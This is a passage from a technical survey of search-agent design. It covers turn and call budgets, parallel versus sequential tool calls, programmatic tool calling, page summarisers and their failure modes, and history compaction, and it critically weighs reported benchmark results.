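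*FALCA* (2026) limits each training attempt by time instead, so that slow web pages don't delay the rest of the batch. But a time limit can interrupt a good search because a website responded slowly. If that attempt gets a reward of zero, the model receives the same misleading signal as in the example with six searches and a limit of four.

### Making long training affordable

Long searches also cost money during training. Ai2's *Introducing DR Tulu 2*, published on 1 December 2026, reports that one training run can generate about 10 million search queries. DR Tulu 2 therefore learns from web pages that the researchers collect and store in advance. In their comparison, using stored pages instead of the live web cut search fees from $4,548 to $17.52, and cut the average time an attempt spent waiting for search results from 186 seconds to 0.8 seconds.

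Running the model itself also takes computation. Attempts in *REDSearcher* (2026) often reach 128,000 tokens, so its training system sends all requests from one attempt to the same processing engine, which can reuse its cached work.

Because searches were cheaper, Ai2 could allow DR Tulu 2 up to 150 tool calls and 128,000 tokens per training attempt. Some earlier open agents had trained with as few as ten calls. The 4-billion-parameter model averages 49.3% over ten benchmarks, compared with 39.6% for the best previous open research agent. The higher limit came with new questions and a new search environment, so these scores don't show how much the limit contributed. Chen and colleagues also found that agents trained on stored pages did as well on the live web as agents trained on it.

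## One tool call per turn or several at once

An agent can run more searches in a fixed number of turns by making several tool calls in each turn. The harness runs these parallel tool calls and returns all the results before the model's next response. The model writes all the calls before seeing any results, so it can't use the results of one call to write another in the same turn.

### Reasons to allow only one

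With one call per turn, each query can use the previous result. If a search reveals a name, the next query can include it. An agent that sends five queries at once may find the name with the first and waste the other four.

One call per turn also makes errors easier to trace, because each result comes from one query and the model responds to one result at a time. When calls are batched, one can fail because it needed another to finish first, as Anthropic's *Parallel tool use* describes. The harness should then return the error, and Claude will repeat the call on its next turn.

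Making one query per turn also simplifies training. Search-R1 does this, so its training program has only one query to extract each time. However, *ParallelSearch* (2025) points out that complex questions can then take many turns, which adds delay if the search engine or the model is slow. *ParallelSearch* therefore trains a model to split a question into parts and search for them at the same time.

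Both OpenAI's and Anthropic's models can make parallel calls unless the operator turns this off. In OpenAI's interface, setting `parallel_tool_calls` to false limits the model to zero or one call per turn, according to OpenAI's *Function calling*. Anthropic's equivalent is `disable_parallel_tool_use`, which goes inside `tool_choice`. When it is on, Claude makes at most one call per turn if `tool_choice` has its default value, and exactly one if `tool_choice` is set to force a call. A search agent needs the default so that it can stop and answer.

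Neither setting limits the number of queries per turn if the search tool accepts a list of them, as the one in *OffSeeker* (2026) does. An operator who wants one query per turn has to allow only one call per turn and one query per call.

Models differ in how many tool calls they make per turn when they are free to choose. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) counted the calls of agents that searched a mathematical library and submitted code for checking. GPT-5.4 made three library searches in 77% of the turns in which it searched, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 made two in 82%. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite always made one call per turn. No model submitted code more than once in a turn, although the harness allowed it, which makes sense because each new attempt can use the feedback on the last one.

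### The Wide and Deep agent

Lin, Liew and colleagues (2026), in *W&D*, tested how the number of calls per turn (width) and the number of turns (depth) affect a search agent. They write the trajectory of an agent that makes one call per turn as

*X*, (*R*₁, *A*₁, *O*₁), …, (*Rₙ*₋₁, *Aₙ*₋₁, *Oₙ*₋₁), (*Rₙ*, *Ŷ*).

*X* is the system prompt and the question. On each turn the model writes some reasoning *R* and a tool call *A*, and the harness returns a result *O*. On the last turn, *n*, the model gives its answer *Ŷ* instead. With *m* parallel calls, the trajectory becomes

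*X*, *U*₁, (*R*₁, {*A*₁¹, …, *A*₁ᵐ}, {*O*₁¹, …, *O*₁ᵐ}), …, *Uₙ*, (*Rₙ*, *Ŷ*).

The superscripts number the calls in a batch. One piece of reasoning now covers *m* calls, which saves output tokens as well as turns.

*U* is an instruction that the harness inserts before every response. It requires the model to make *m* or *m* + 1 tool calls in a single response if it needs tools. Lin and colleagues first tried putting this instruction once in the system prompt, but the model followed it less reliably. They also told the agent how many turns it had left and forced it to answer at the limit.

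The main tests used GPT-5 at medium reasoning effort on the first 100 BrowseComp questions. The agent had a Google search tool and a page reader that used a second model to extract the requested information. The table gives the share of correct answers, with the average number of turns in brackets.

| Turn limit | 1 call per turn | 2 calls | 3 calls | 5 calls | 8 calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
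| 10 | 44% (9.7) | 45% (9.6) | 48% (9.2) | 53% (9.1) | 56% (10.0) |
| 25 | 55% (20.3) | 62% (17.4) | 68% (16.0) | 65% (15.6) | 67% (13.4) |
| 50 | 60% (31.9) | 63% (26.5) | 66% (21.0) | 64% (18.4) | 65% (15.7) |
| 100 | 66% (45.7) | 68% (27.1) | 68% (23.8) | 60% (19.9) | 63% (15.2) |
| 150 | 70% (49.8) | 66% (26.2) | 73% (21.0) | not run | not run |

With a limit of ten turns, each increase in the number of calls per turn raised the score. With a limit of 100 turns, two or three calls per turn scored highest, and five or eight scored slightly lower than a single call.

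Parallel calls also saved money and time. With one call per turn, the agent reached 66%, cost $102.50 per 100 questions, and took about 25 minutes per question. With three calls per turn, it reached 68%, cost $65.70 per 100 questions, and took about 15 minutes per question.

### Why fewer turns cost less

In the earlier cost example, 30 turns with one call each required 1,365,000 input tokens. Suppose the agent makes the same 30 calls in ten turns of three, so that each turn adds 9,000 tokens instead of 3,000. The input is then

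10 × 2,000 + 9,000 × (10 × 9)/2 = 425,000 tokens.

The agent retrieves the same amount of text either way, and the final trajectory contains 92,000 tokens in both cases. The model reads fewer tokens because it re-reads the trajectory nine times instead of 29. Caching shrinks the advantage a little. At the cached prices used earlier, the input cost falls from about 24 cents to about 10.

Lin and colleagues measured a smaller saving, 36%. One likely reason is that their parallel agent made more calls in total. If the cost figures come from the runs with a limit of 100 turns, the agent made roughly 68 calls per question when it made three per turn, compared with 45 when it made one per turn.

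Models that make fewer calls per turn also tend to use more tokens in *E-Bench* (2026), a test of tool use in product settings. Seed-2.1-Pro, for example, averaged 1.80 calls per turn and 1.25 million tokens per task. This comparison across models is weaker evidence than the cost comparison for GPT-5, because the models differ in many other ways.

### How much of the accuracy gain is real

A score near 66% on 100 questions has a standard error of almost 5 points, so most of the differences in the table could be chance. For example, the score with three calls per turn rose from 68% to 73% when the limit rose from 100 turns to 150, but runs averaged fewer than 24 turns under both limits, so few can have used the extra turns. The drop from 68% to 63% between three and eight calls per turn at 100 turns is equally weak evidence that too many calls do harm. The rise from 44% to 56% at ten turns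 is more convincing because the score went up at every step.

The wider agents also made many more calls. Counting every turn except the last as a full batch gives a rough total:

| Calls per turn | Turn limit | Estimated calls per question | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 45 | 66% |
| 3 | 25 | 45 | 68% |
| 5 | 10 | 41 | 53% |
| 3 | 100 | 68 | 68% |
| 8 | 10 | 72 | 56% |

With 45 calls each, the agent making one call per turn and the agent making three did about equally well, but the second needed only a third as many turns. Fitting a similar number of calls into ten turns lowered the score by more than ten points. The low turn limit may cause part of this loss, because it stops the agent from spending extra calls on the hardest questions. Even so, with ten turns, making eight calls per turn probably helped because the agent got about eight times as many calls, not because it issued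 them together.

Lin and colleagues also report gains for Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and for GPT-5 on two other benchmarks. Open models gained little. With three calls per turn, DeepSeek-V3.2 rose from 38% to 39% and Qwen3-235B from 8% to 11%, which is three more correct answers. Qwen3-235B also averaged 52.1 turns instead of 18.5, so it made almost nine times as many calls.

On the full BrowseComp set, GPT-5 scored 62.2% at medium effort with parallel calls, while OpenAI reported 54.9% at high effort. Lin and colleagues did not run the full set with one call per turn, so differences between their harness and OpenAI's could explain the gap.

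### Three proposed explanations

Lin and colleagues read some of the trajectories and propose three reasons why parallel calls might raise accuracy.

Lin and colleagues first suggest that a wider search lets the model choose a more credible source. One question asked what share of parliamentary seats in Northern Africa women held in 2021, according to the United Nations. The one-call agent queried a database and answered 22.25%. The parallel agent found 24.3% in the UN's Statistical Yearbook, which matched the reference answer. They call the database unofficial, but the one-call agent described it as UN data. The two answers may therefore be conflicting UN figures, with the parallel agent finding the one the question writer used.

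Repeated calls may also help by exposing faulty tools. When a page reader made up Virginia Tech's tuition fees from an empty file, the one-call agent accepted the figures. The parallel agent had requested the same information several times and noticed that the answers differed.

The third explanation is that the model splits a complicated request into simpler queries. For a question about a football match played between 1990 and 1994, the one-call agent put the referee's nationality, the yellow cards, the substitutions and the years into a single query and got poor results. The parallel agent searched separately for matches refereed by two Brazilians, José Roberto Wright at the 1990 World Cup and Renato Marsiglia at the 1994 World Cup.

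An agent could do all of these things with one call per turn, for example by sending the two referee queries one after the other or reading the same file twice. The instruction to make several calls may lead the model to do checking and splitting that it would otherwise skip. Testing this would require telling a one-call agent to do the same checking and splitting. Lin and colleagues also don't report how often each pattern occurred, so we can't tell from the examples how much each one contributed to the scores.

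### Starting wide and narrowing

A fixed width may be wasteful, since an agent needs many leads at the start and perhaps only one fact at the end. Lin and colleagues compared five schedules with a limit of 100 turns:

| Schedule | Calls in turns 1–25 | Turns 26–50 | After turn 50 | Correct | Average turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One throughout | 1 | 1 | 1 | 66% | 45.7 |
| Three throughout | 3 | 3 | 3 | 68% | 23.8 |
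| Widening | 1 | 2 | 3 | 63% | 36.5 |
| Narrowing | 3 | 2 | 1 | 74% | 23.5 |
| Model chooses | 1 to 4 | 1 to 4 | 1 to 4 | 72% | 26.6 |

The narrowing schedule did best, and Lin and colleagues conclude that agents should explore first and focus later. Budget Tracker's advice follows the same idea. But for the first 25 turns, an agent on the narrowing schedule gets the same instructions as one that makes three calls per turn throughout. Both averaged fewer than 24 turns, so many runs must have ended before the instructions differed. The whole six-point gain would have to come from the longer runs, and much of it is probably due to chance.

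In the last version, the model estimated its progress before each turn and chose how many calls to make, with advice to make fewer as it neared the answer. Lin and colleagues take its score as a sign that models can't yet choose the best number of calls. But a difference of two questions out of 100 is too small to support that conclusion, and letting the model choose may work just as well as the fixed schedule.

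### Questions that need one search after another

Some questions limit how much parallel calls can help. *SearchAtlas* (2026) distinguishes sequential constraints, where the agent has to identify one thing before the next clue makes sense, from parallel constraints, where it can check several clues against the same candidate or source. Agents' searches on sequential questions formed longer chains, and the agent usually used each piece of evidence within the next few turns and then moved on.

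Suppose the question is whether the birthplace of a film's director has more inhabitants than Lyon. The agent needs four facts: the director's name, the birthplace, its population and Lyon's population. It can look up the director and Lyon's population together, but it needs the director's name to find the birthplace, and the birthplace to find its population. The search therefore takes at least three turns, however many calls the harness allows per turn, unless the model already knows or guesses one of the facts.

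Many BrowseComp questions combine both patterns. Finding Plastic Man may take a chain of searches, but once the agent has the name, it can check his television show, his backstory and his habit of addressing the audience at once. Guessing can also shorten a chain. The parallel agent in the football example could search for two referees' matches together because it already had their names, from memory or an earlier search.

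In *ParaAgent* (Yue, Wang and colleagues, 2026), before using a set of tools, the model lists the calls it plans to make and which ones need the results of others. It then issues every call whose inputs are ready, removes those calls from the plan and repeats. The paper tests this mainly on tasks that combine software services, so it's unclear how well it would work for web search, where the agent often can't predict what it will need next.

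### Tests with equal numbers of searches

*CHART* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) avoids the main weakness of the Wide and Deep tests. It compares two agents trained from the same 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, each with a budget of about 25 searches. One could take 25 turns with one call each, and the other could take five turns with up to five calls each.

| Average per question | One call per turn | Up to five calls per turn |
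|---|---|---|
| Correct | 47.3% | 51.3% |
| Searches | 10.9 | 10.5 |
| Turns | 10.9 | 2.5 |
| Input tokens | 67,000 | 26,500 |

The parallel agent read 60% fewer tokens while running nearly the same number of searches, which is good evidence that making several calls at once reduces token use. The evidence on accuracy is much weaker, because the four-point difference is six questions out of 150 and the researchers ran the test only once.

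Another result from the same paper suggests that parallel calls may have only a small effect on accuracy. Zhang and colleagues tested two more versions of the agent with 12 new system prompts that did not ask for parallel searches. One version made parallel calls on 2% of its turns and answered 49.6% of questions correctly. The other made them on 89% of its turns and answered 51.3% correctly. Both had five turns, so the second could search far more, but it scored only 1.7 points higher. On a shopping task, however, it led by 5.6 points.

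These two versions differ because of how they learned to search in parallel. Ordinary reinforcement learning tied parallel searching to the wording of the prompt. An agent trained with a single prompt made parallel calls on 91% of its turns under that prompt, but on only 2% under prompts that hinted at parallel calls or didn't mention them. An operator who rewrote such an agent's system prompt could therefore lose parallel searching without noticing, and costs would rise. *CHART* instead trains on a few prompts at a time and replaces each one after the model has learned to search in parallel under it.

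### Calling tools from code

A model can also make many calls in one turn by writing a program that makes them. In Anthropic's *Programmatic tool calling*, the model writes Python code that calls the search tool like an ordinary function. The code pauses at each call while the harness runs the tool. The result goes back to the code, and the model sees only the program's final output.

This removes one restriction on parallel calls, because a later call in the program can use an earlier result. It works only if the code can extract what the next call needs from that result. Code can easily copy a director's name from a database field, but it is hard to write code that determines which of ten web pages is trustworthy.

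OpenAI's *Programmatic Tool Calling* recommends direct calls for adaptive search, in which each result should influence the model's next decision. Anthropic, by contrast, lists search among the best uses of programmatic calling, because code can filter long results before the model reads them. But it also advises against programmatic calling when the model has to reason about each result before the next call. So both companies would let the model choose the next query when that choice needs judgement, and code can still shorten the results.

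In Anthropic's *Increase web search accuracy and efficiency with dynamic filtering* (2026), Claude wrote code to discard irrelevant parts of search results and web pages. Claude Sonnet 4.6's score on BrowseComp rose from 33.3% to 46.6%, and Claude Opus 4.6's rose from 45.3% to 61.6%. Over these and two similar tests, the agents used 24% fewer input tokens. Opus 4.6's price-weighted token use still increased, probably because the model had to write the code and output tokens cost more than input tokens. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of making several calls in one program from the effect of reading less text.

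*Programmatic Search Agents* (2026) compares an agent that searches by writing programs with one that can send parallel queries. On 128 questions from BrowseComp-Plus, the program-writing agent scored 11.7 to 13.3 points higher when the agents were limited to between 30 and 50 decisions. With a limit of ten decisions, it scored 35.2% and the parallel agent 39.1%, a difference of five questions. The parallel agent scored between 31% and 39% at every limit, while the text in its context at the last step grew from 31,700 tokens to 141,600. The additional text may have kept its score from rising by making the evidence harder to use.

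Code is also more reliable for very large batches. *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (Patel, Sen and colleagues, 2026) tested models on batches of up to 100 independent calls. When Claude Sonnet 5 called the tools directly, it completed batches of up to 70 calls but began omitting calls at 72 and never completed a batch of 100. It made all 100 when it wrote a program. GPT-5.6 Sol made all 100 even when it called the tools directly. Code used fewer tokens only above about 26 calls, because the instructions for writing it also use tokens. The tools only returned their inputs, so the test measured whether models could issue the calls, not whether they could use the results.

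Programmatic tool calling can cost more than it saves when the chains of calls are short. In Anthropic's tests on simulated customer service, where each turn needed one or two calls in sequence, it raised costs by about 8% and left scores unchanged. On a project-management test with 75 tools, it cut billed input tokens by about 38%, also with no change in accuracy.

Anthropic's setting for one call per turn doesn't work with programmatic calling. An operator who wants to cap searches has to count the calls inside each program, because a turn limit would allow any number of them.

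## Summarising each page before the agent reads it

Many search agents use a second language model, the summariser, to pick out the parts of a web page that bear on a question, because ordinary code can strip out the menus but can't easily find the relevant sentences. The agent gives its page-reading tool a web address and a description of the information it needs. The harness downloads the page and passes it to the summariser with that description. The agent receives only the summariser's reply.

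The page reader in *SearchArt* (2026) works this way. The one in *Search More, Think Less* (2026) returns the summary along with supporting evidence and a note on why it is relevant. In *SimpleSearch-VL* (2026), the agent's own model writes the summary in a separate call.

### What the agent saves and gives up

In the earlier cost example, a 30-turn run read 1,365,000 input tokens because every turn added 3,000 tokens for the model to re-read. Suppose 2,500 of those come from a page, and a 300-token summary takes their place. Each turn then adds 800 tokens, and the agent reads

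60,000 + 800 × 435 = 408,000 tokens.

The summariser reads each of the 29 pages once, which adds 72,500 tokens, often billed at a cheaper model's rate. The total is about 35% of the original.

However, the agent can't check the summary against the original page. It can't tell whether the summariser copied a figure correctly, left out a qualification or received any text at all. It can request the page again with a different statement of need, but it will get another summary.

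### Adding a summariser to Search-R1

Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Strategies for More Efficient and Accurate Agentic RAG*, changed what the finished 7-billion-parameter Search-R1 model receives after each search, without retraining it. They tested two changes, separately and together:

- **Contextualisation.** GPT-4.1-mini reads the user's question, the new passages and its notes from earlier searches. It adds anything useful to the notes and must keep what is already there.
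- **De-duplication.** The harness replaces passages the model has already seen with the next ones in the search engine's ranking.

The test used 500 questions from HotpotQA and Natural Questions.

| Version | Exactly right | Right according to GPT-4.1-mini | Searches per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 alone | 46.4% | 53.8% | 2.39 |
| Contextualisation | 49.0% | 57.4% | 2.14 |
| De-duplication | 47.8% | 56.0% | 2.50 |
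| Both | 48.0% | 56.8% | 2.15 |

Sharma and colleagues report that with contextualisation, exact matches rose by 5.6% and turns fell by 10.5%, both in relative terms. The score rose by 2.6 percentage points, or 13 questions out of 500, which could be chance. The agent made one fewer search for every four questions, but the system needed about two calls to GPT-4.1-mini per question, so it may well cost more to run.

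It's also unclear how much of the gain comes from summarising. GPT-4.1-mini is a stronger model than the agent, and its instructions don't forbid it to use its own knowledge, so its notes could contain the answer. The obvious test is to have Search-R1 write its own notes, which the researchers left to future work. According to the paper's description, the agent still reads the newest passages alongside the notes, although the diagram suggests that the notes replace them.

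The de-duplication result is some evidence that notes could help. Search-R1's score rose slightly when it was not shown passages from earlier searches again, though it should have fallen if the model was repeating searches because it had forgotten those passages. When the researchers read the runs, they found that the first results often contained the necessary fact and the model had failed to pick it out.

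In *RECON*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained agents in the Search-R1 setup that saw a small model's summary of each set of search results instead of the results themselves. The 7-billion-parameter agent's average context fell from 948 tokens to 620, and its time per question fell from 28.8 seconds to 19.9, including the time spent summarising. Its average score over seven sets of questions rose only slightly, from 43.1% to 44.4%.

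The 3-billion-parameter agent gained more, from 30.3% to 34.7%, but nearly half of that gain came from one set of just 125 questions. Both agents also had up to five searches with five passages per search, while the original Search-R1 had up to three searches with three passages per search. The savings are therefore better established than the gains in accuracy.

### Effects on training

Wu and colleagues at Tencent report that summarising retrieved documents with an auxiliary model made training more stable and allowed longer searches. The benefit carried over to setups that return raw search results. The searches could probably run longer because summaries leave room for more turns in the context window.

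A poor summariser can hurt the agent's performance. Xu and colleagues normally train theirs first to recognise relevant passages and then to imitate GPT-4o-mini's summaries. When they skipped the first stage, the 7-billion-parameter agent's training collapsed, and it scored 30.4% at the last checkpoint they report before the collapse. The 3-billion-parameter agent finished training but scored 29.5%, slightly below Search-R1 without summaries.

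The second model's quality matters after training too. In *Pushing Test-Time Scaling Limits of Deep Search with Asymmetric Verification* (2025), an agent based on GLM-4.5 scored 12% on BrowseComp when GPT-4o-mini extracted information for it and 19% when the stronger K2 did. The second model also sent follow-up queries and chose which links to open, so better summaries may explain only part of the gap.

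### The Virginia Tech example

The made-up tuition fees in the Wide and Deep study came from the summariser, Gemini 2.5 Flash with its reasoning mode off. Lin and colleagues report that the one-call agent and the parallel agent had both found the right PDF. An ordinary technical fault then became a false fact:

1. The page reader failed to extract any text from the PDF.
2. The harness still sent the agent's request to the summariser, with nothing for it to read.
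3. The summariser invented tuition figures.
4. The one-call agent accepted them as the contents of the PDF.
5. The parallel agent, whose repeated requests had returned conflicting figures, searched again and found the correct ones.

Repeating the request worked because the summariser invented something different each time. It would have failed if the summariser had memorised an outdated figure and repeated it. A safeguard that takes less compute is for the harness to check whether the page reader returned any text and, if not, to report an error without calling the summariser.

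### How page summaries fail

Invention from an empty page is one of several ways a summary can mislead. In these made-up examples, an agent is researching a bridge:

| Failure | Source text | Summary |
|---|---|---|
| Omission because the request was too narrow ("When did it open?") | "The bridge, designed by Ada Kerr, opened in 1931." | "The bridge opened in 1931." |
| Changed date | "Work began in 1928 and the bridge opened in 1931." | "The bridge opened in 1928." |
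| Lost uncertainty | "Kerr may have designed the bridge, but no drawings survive." | "Kerr designed the bridge." |
| Merged sources | One page: "Ada Kerr, an engineer, designed the bridge." Another: "Ada Kerr, a swimmer, was born in Leeds." | "Ada Kerr, who designed the bridge, was born in Leeds." |
| Invention | (no text) | "The bridge opened in 1934." |

A fact missing from a summary does no harm until the agent needs it, perhaps many turns later. By then the agent has no sign that, for example, the page it consulted for an opening date also named the designer. The summarisers in *SimpleSearch-VL* and *VistaHop* (2026) therefore cover a page's main points as well as whatever the agent requested. But both limit the summary to five sentences, and the *VistaHop* summariser reads only the first 30,000 characters of a page, so it misses any answer that appears further down.

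A summary that drops a source's uncertainty can also make an agent stop too soon. If it changes "may have designed" to "designed", the agent loses a reason to look for a second source. Merging is a particular risk when the summariser reads several documents at once, as in *RECON*.

### How often summaries go wrong

One of *RECON*'s authors checked 100 summaries by hand and judged that 14 had lost information needed for the answer, such as names, dates or quantities. The paper's examples suggest that this count may be too high, because in one of them the search engine failed rather than the summariser. The question asked what "HP" means in a video game, but the passages shown were about Hewlett-Packard, and the summary correctly stated that they didn't define the term.

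The paper's example of a successful summary gives the number of episodes in a television series, but the paper's outline of the retrieved passages doesn't include that number. The summariser may have taken it from the passages or produced it from its training data, and an agent that sees only the summary couldn't tell which.

Zhan, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?*, measured unsupported claims on a larger scale. They split the intermediate summaries and final reports of six research agents, including Google's and OpenAI's, into single claims and compared each claim with the documents the agent had retrieved. Depending on the agent, 9.8% to 15.1% of claims had no support in any of those documents. Another 7.5% to 21.4% cited a document that didn't support them, though a different retrieved document did.

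These rates don't apply directly to page summaries, because they also include errors the agent made after reading. They are probably higher than in ordinary use, since Zhan and colleagues selected questions that tended to produce such errors and added 25 that had no answer. Their automatic checker was wrong about 13% of the time on one standard set of scientific claims, so some of the "unsupported" claims may have been sound.

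Agents often repeat false claims from the summaries they are given. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (Yang, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on five-sentence summaries, supplied by a second model, of documents the agents never saw. The researchers replaced one main claim in each summary with a false one. For example, they described the Transformer, a model design built on attention, as using convolution. On average, 14 models repeated the false claim 40.1% of the time. They were more likely to do so for papers published after their training data ended, which they couldn't check against memory. When agents instead had to use a similarly altered report to answer questions about a long text, the rate was 94.7%.

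Telling six of the models to verify doubtful results with more tool calls lowered the rate only from 39.0% to 35.2%. Yang and colleagues stored and reused the summaries, so a second request for the same document probably returned the same false claim, whereas each request in the Virginia Tech case produced newly invented content. Telling the models to compare results with what they already knew lowered the rate further, to 29.3%, but also reduced accuracy with correct summaries from 68.1% to 63.7%.

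### Quoting the page

A summariser can return quotations instead of a paraphrase. *ACL-Verbatim* (2026) instructs its summariser to copy complete sentences or paragraphs exactly, list them under the document they came from, and return an empty list if a document contains nothing relevant. The summariser may still change the wording, but a program can search the page for each quotation and reject any that isn't there.

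In the bridge examples, this check would reject the invented opening date, because no quotation can match an empty page. It would also keep the words "may have designed" if the summariser quoted the whole sentence. The agent would see that the two statements about Ada Kerr came from different documents, but it would still have to work out that they describe different people. Quotation does not prevent omissions, since the summariser still decides what to copy. *Search More, Think Less* also allows "minimally edited passages" as evidence, and an exact-match check would reject any that the summariser had altered.

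### Keeping the page within reach

*Fetch-then-Explore* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) removes the summariser. Its harness saves each page as a file and gives the agent only the file's name and length. The agent can search the saved files for a word or pattern, which returns the matching lines with their line numbers. It can also read up to 200 lines from any point. A fact that seemed unimportant at first remains available, and the agent reads the original wording.

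The researchers compared this with other ways of reading pages on 200 BrowseComp questions, using the same search engine throughout:

| What the agent could read | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3.5-122B | DeepSeek-V4-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search-result snippets only | 27.5% | 37.5% | 62.0% |
| An excerpt matched to its stated need | 30.5% | 43.5% | 63.5% |
| A summary | 37.5% | 48.0% | 64.0% |
| Saved pages, by line | 44.5% | 52.5% | 70.5% |

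Summaries beat excerpts with all three models, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored only two points higher with summaries than with snippets. Qwen3.5-35B wrote the summaries in every test, so DeepSeek was relying on a weaker model to read the pages.

Agents did best with saved pages throughout. They returned to 12% to 20% of saved pages after looking at something else, compared with 6% to 10% of pages when they received summaries. On WideSearch, which asks agents to fill in large tables, the two methods scored within about a point of each other. One likely reason is that the agent already knows from the table's columns what to request from each page, so it makes fewer requests that are too narrow.

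Each score is the best of three runs, which adds to the uncertainty of a 200-question test. Another of the paper's results shows how large that uncertainty may be. When Liu and colleagues prevented Qwen3.5-122B from searching all its saved files at once, its score fell by seven points, or 14 questions, even though it had used that ability on only five questions. Most of the drop must have another cause, possibly chance, and the drop is as large as the biggest lead that saved pages had over summaries. The size of any one lead is therefore weaker evidence for saved pages than the fact that all three models scored higher with them.

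## Summarising the whole history so that the search can continue

Page summaries slow the growth of the trajectory but don't stop it. In the earlier example, an agent filled a 128,000-token context window after 42 turns. Compaction replaces the whole trajectory with a shorter text so that the search can go on. If that agent continued from its prompt and a 2,000-token summary, it would have room for about 41 more turns.

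Compaction also reduces re-reading. Sixty turns use 5,430,000 input tokens without it. Summarising once, halfway through, reduces the total to about 2,880,000, including the tokens the summariser reads.

### The ReSum loop

Wu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ReSum*, describe a form of compaction that works with existing search agents:

1. The agent starts from the question and searches in the usual loop.
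2. When the history approaches the context limit, a second model summarises it.
3. The harness deletes the history and gives the agent the question and the summary.
4. The agent goes on searching, and the cycle repeats until it answers or uses up its tool calls (usually 60), which counts as a failure.

Each later summary condenses the previous one along with everything since, so an early fact has to survive every summary.

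The summariser's prompt allows only information that the history states clearly, and forbids uncertain information. This should prevent the summariser from turning "may have designed" into "designed". But it could also make the summariser drop a partly confirmed candidate, which may be the agent's best lead.

To build the summariser, Wu and colleagues had GPT-OSS-120B summarise the runs of a search agent called WebSailor. They then fine-tuned the smaller Qwen3-30B on more than 9,000 of these histories and summaries. The table shows how much each replacement for the history raised the score above the plain loop's. The gains are averages over WebSailor agents with 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters on GAIA, BrowseComp and BrowseComp-ZH.

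| What the agent continued from | Average gain in points |
|---|---|
| The latest 22,000 tokens of history | 0.3 |
| Summary by the original Qwen3-30B | 0.6 |
| Summary by the fine-tuned Qwen3-30B | 4.5 |
| Summary by GPT-OSS-120B | 7.2 |

All four versions let the agent search past its 32,000-token limit, with the same cap of 60 calls. The first two gained almost nothing, so being able to continue doesn't explain the improvement by itself. Some of it may come from the summariser's reasoning. In one published example, the fine-tuned model's summary contains the answer and the reasons it fits. That summariser raised the 3-billion-parameter agent's score by 6.2 points and the 30-billion-parameter agent's by only 1.9.

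### Training on a run split into segments

A run with *K* summaries has *K* + 1 segments. In reinforcement learning, Wu and colleagues treat each segment as a separate training example that begins with the question and the latest summary. They score only the final answer, as 1 or 0, and give every segment of a run the same advantage. To calculate this advantage, they use the earlier GRPO formula and divide the result by the standard deviation of the rewards.

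Suppose two of eight attempts are right. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so a correct run gets +1.73 and a wrong one gets −0.58. Two summaries split a correct run into three segments, and each segment gets +1.73, even if the first one followed a dead end. The training objective averages over segments, so this run counts three times as much as a run with no summary. The summariser doesn't change during this training.

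After training on 1,000 questions, the 30-billion-parameter agent reached 33.3% on BrowseComp-ZH and 18.3% on BrowseComp:

| Training | Method at test time | BrowseComp-ZH | BrowseComp |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Plain loop | 23.9% | 12.8% |
| None | Summaries | 24.1% | 16.0% |
| Plain loop | Plain loop | 23.3% | 14.3% |
| Plain loop | Summaries | 29.3% | 15.0% |
| Summaries | Summaries | 33.3% | 18.3% |

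The last two rows show that training with summaries adds 4.0 and 3.3 points. Even these gains may not come from the summaries alone, because training with summaries allowed 60 calls per attempt and plain training allowed 40, so the agent could also practise longer searches.

### Larger context windows

Wu and colleagues also tested a stronger agent, Tongyi-DeepResearch-30B, with windows of up to 128,000 tokens. These are its BrowseComp scores:

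| Context window | Most calls allowed | Plain loop | Summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 40 | 27.7% | 34.5% |
| 48,000 | 60 | 32.8% | 38.2% |
| 64,000 | 80 | 36.3% | 40.3% |
| 96,000 | 100 | 39.8% | 41.0% |
| 128,000 | 120 | 42.2% | 44.5% |

The advantage of summarising shrinks from 6.8 to 2.3 points as the context window grows. On BrowseComp-ZH, it is 2.6 points at 32,000 tokens, 5.0 at 64,000 and 0.9 at 128,000.

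The call budget grew with the window, so either could explain the rise down each column. Within a row, both methods had the same budget, but the plain agent could not always use it. When its window filled up, the harness ended the run as a failure without letting the agent guess. Some of the summarising agent's lead must therefore come from calls the plain agent never got to make. Extra calls can't explain the whole lead, because the summarising agent with 32,000 tokens and 40 calls beat the plain agent with 48,000 tokens and 60 calls.

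### Extra searches or a better summary

Wu and colleagues report call counts only for successful runs, but Xia, Wang and colleagues (2026) counted them for all runs in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Context Rot in Long-horizon Search*. They gave two large open models 100 BrowseComp questions five times, with a limit of 100 turns.

| Method | Qwen3.5-397B: correct | Calls | GLM-4.7: correct | Calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
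| Plain loop | 35.0% | 21.7 | 33.8% | 27.7 |
| Summarise at 32,000 tokens | 46.6% | 57.7 | 49.0% | 62.8 |
| Delete old tool results at 32,000 tokens | 44.6% | 40.8 | 46.0% | 46.3 |

Deleting all tool results except the latest gave Qwen more than four-fifths of the gain from summarising, with about half as many extra calls. So for these models, most of the benefit seems to come from continuing with a shorter context rather than from the summary itself. That differs from the WebSailor results, where the quality of the summary mattered a great deal. One likely reason is that deletion keeps the agent's own reasoning, where a strong model may already have noted its main findings.

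The plain agents rarely filled their context windows. Qwen had a window of 256,000 tokens, but 53.4% of its runs ended when it gave up or gave a wrong answer it was unsure of. Summaries cut this share to 2.4%, although 38.0% of runs with summaries ended without an answer. Asking the plain agent to keep searching, up to twice per run, only lowered the share from 53.4% to 53.0%.

Xia and colleagues conclude that a record of failed searches makes models stop too soon, and that compaction helps by removing that record. Their evidence is that runs with more failed steps were more likely to stop too soon than other runs of similar length. Harder questions would also produce this pattern, but they wouldn't explain why clearing the history helps when asking for more searches doesn't.

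More calls also bring diminishing returns. When the researchers lowered Qwen's summary threshold from 64,000 tokens to 32,000, its calls rose from 41.7 to 57.7 per question, but its score rose only from 45.0% to 46.6%, a gain that could be due to chance.

### SLIM

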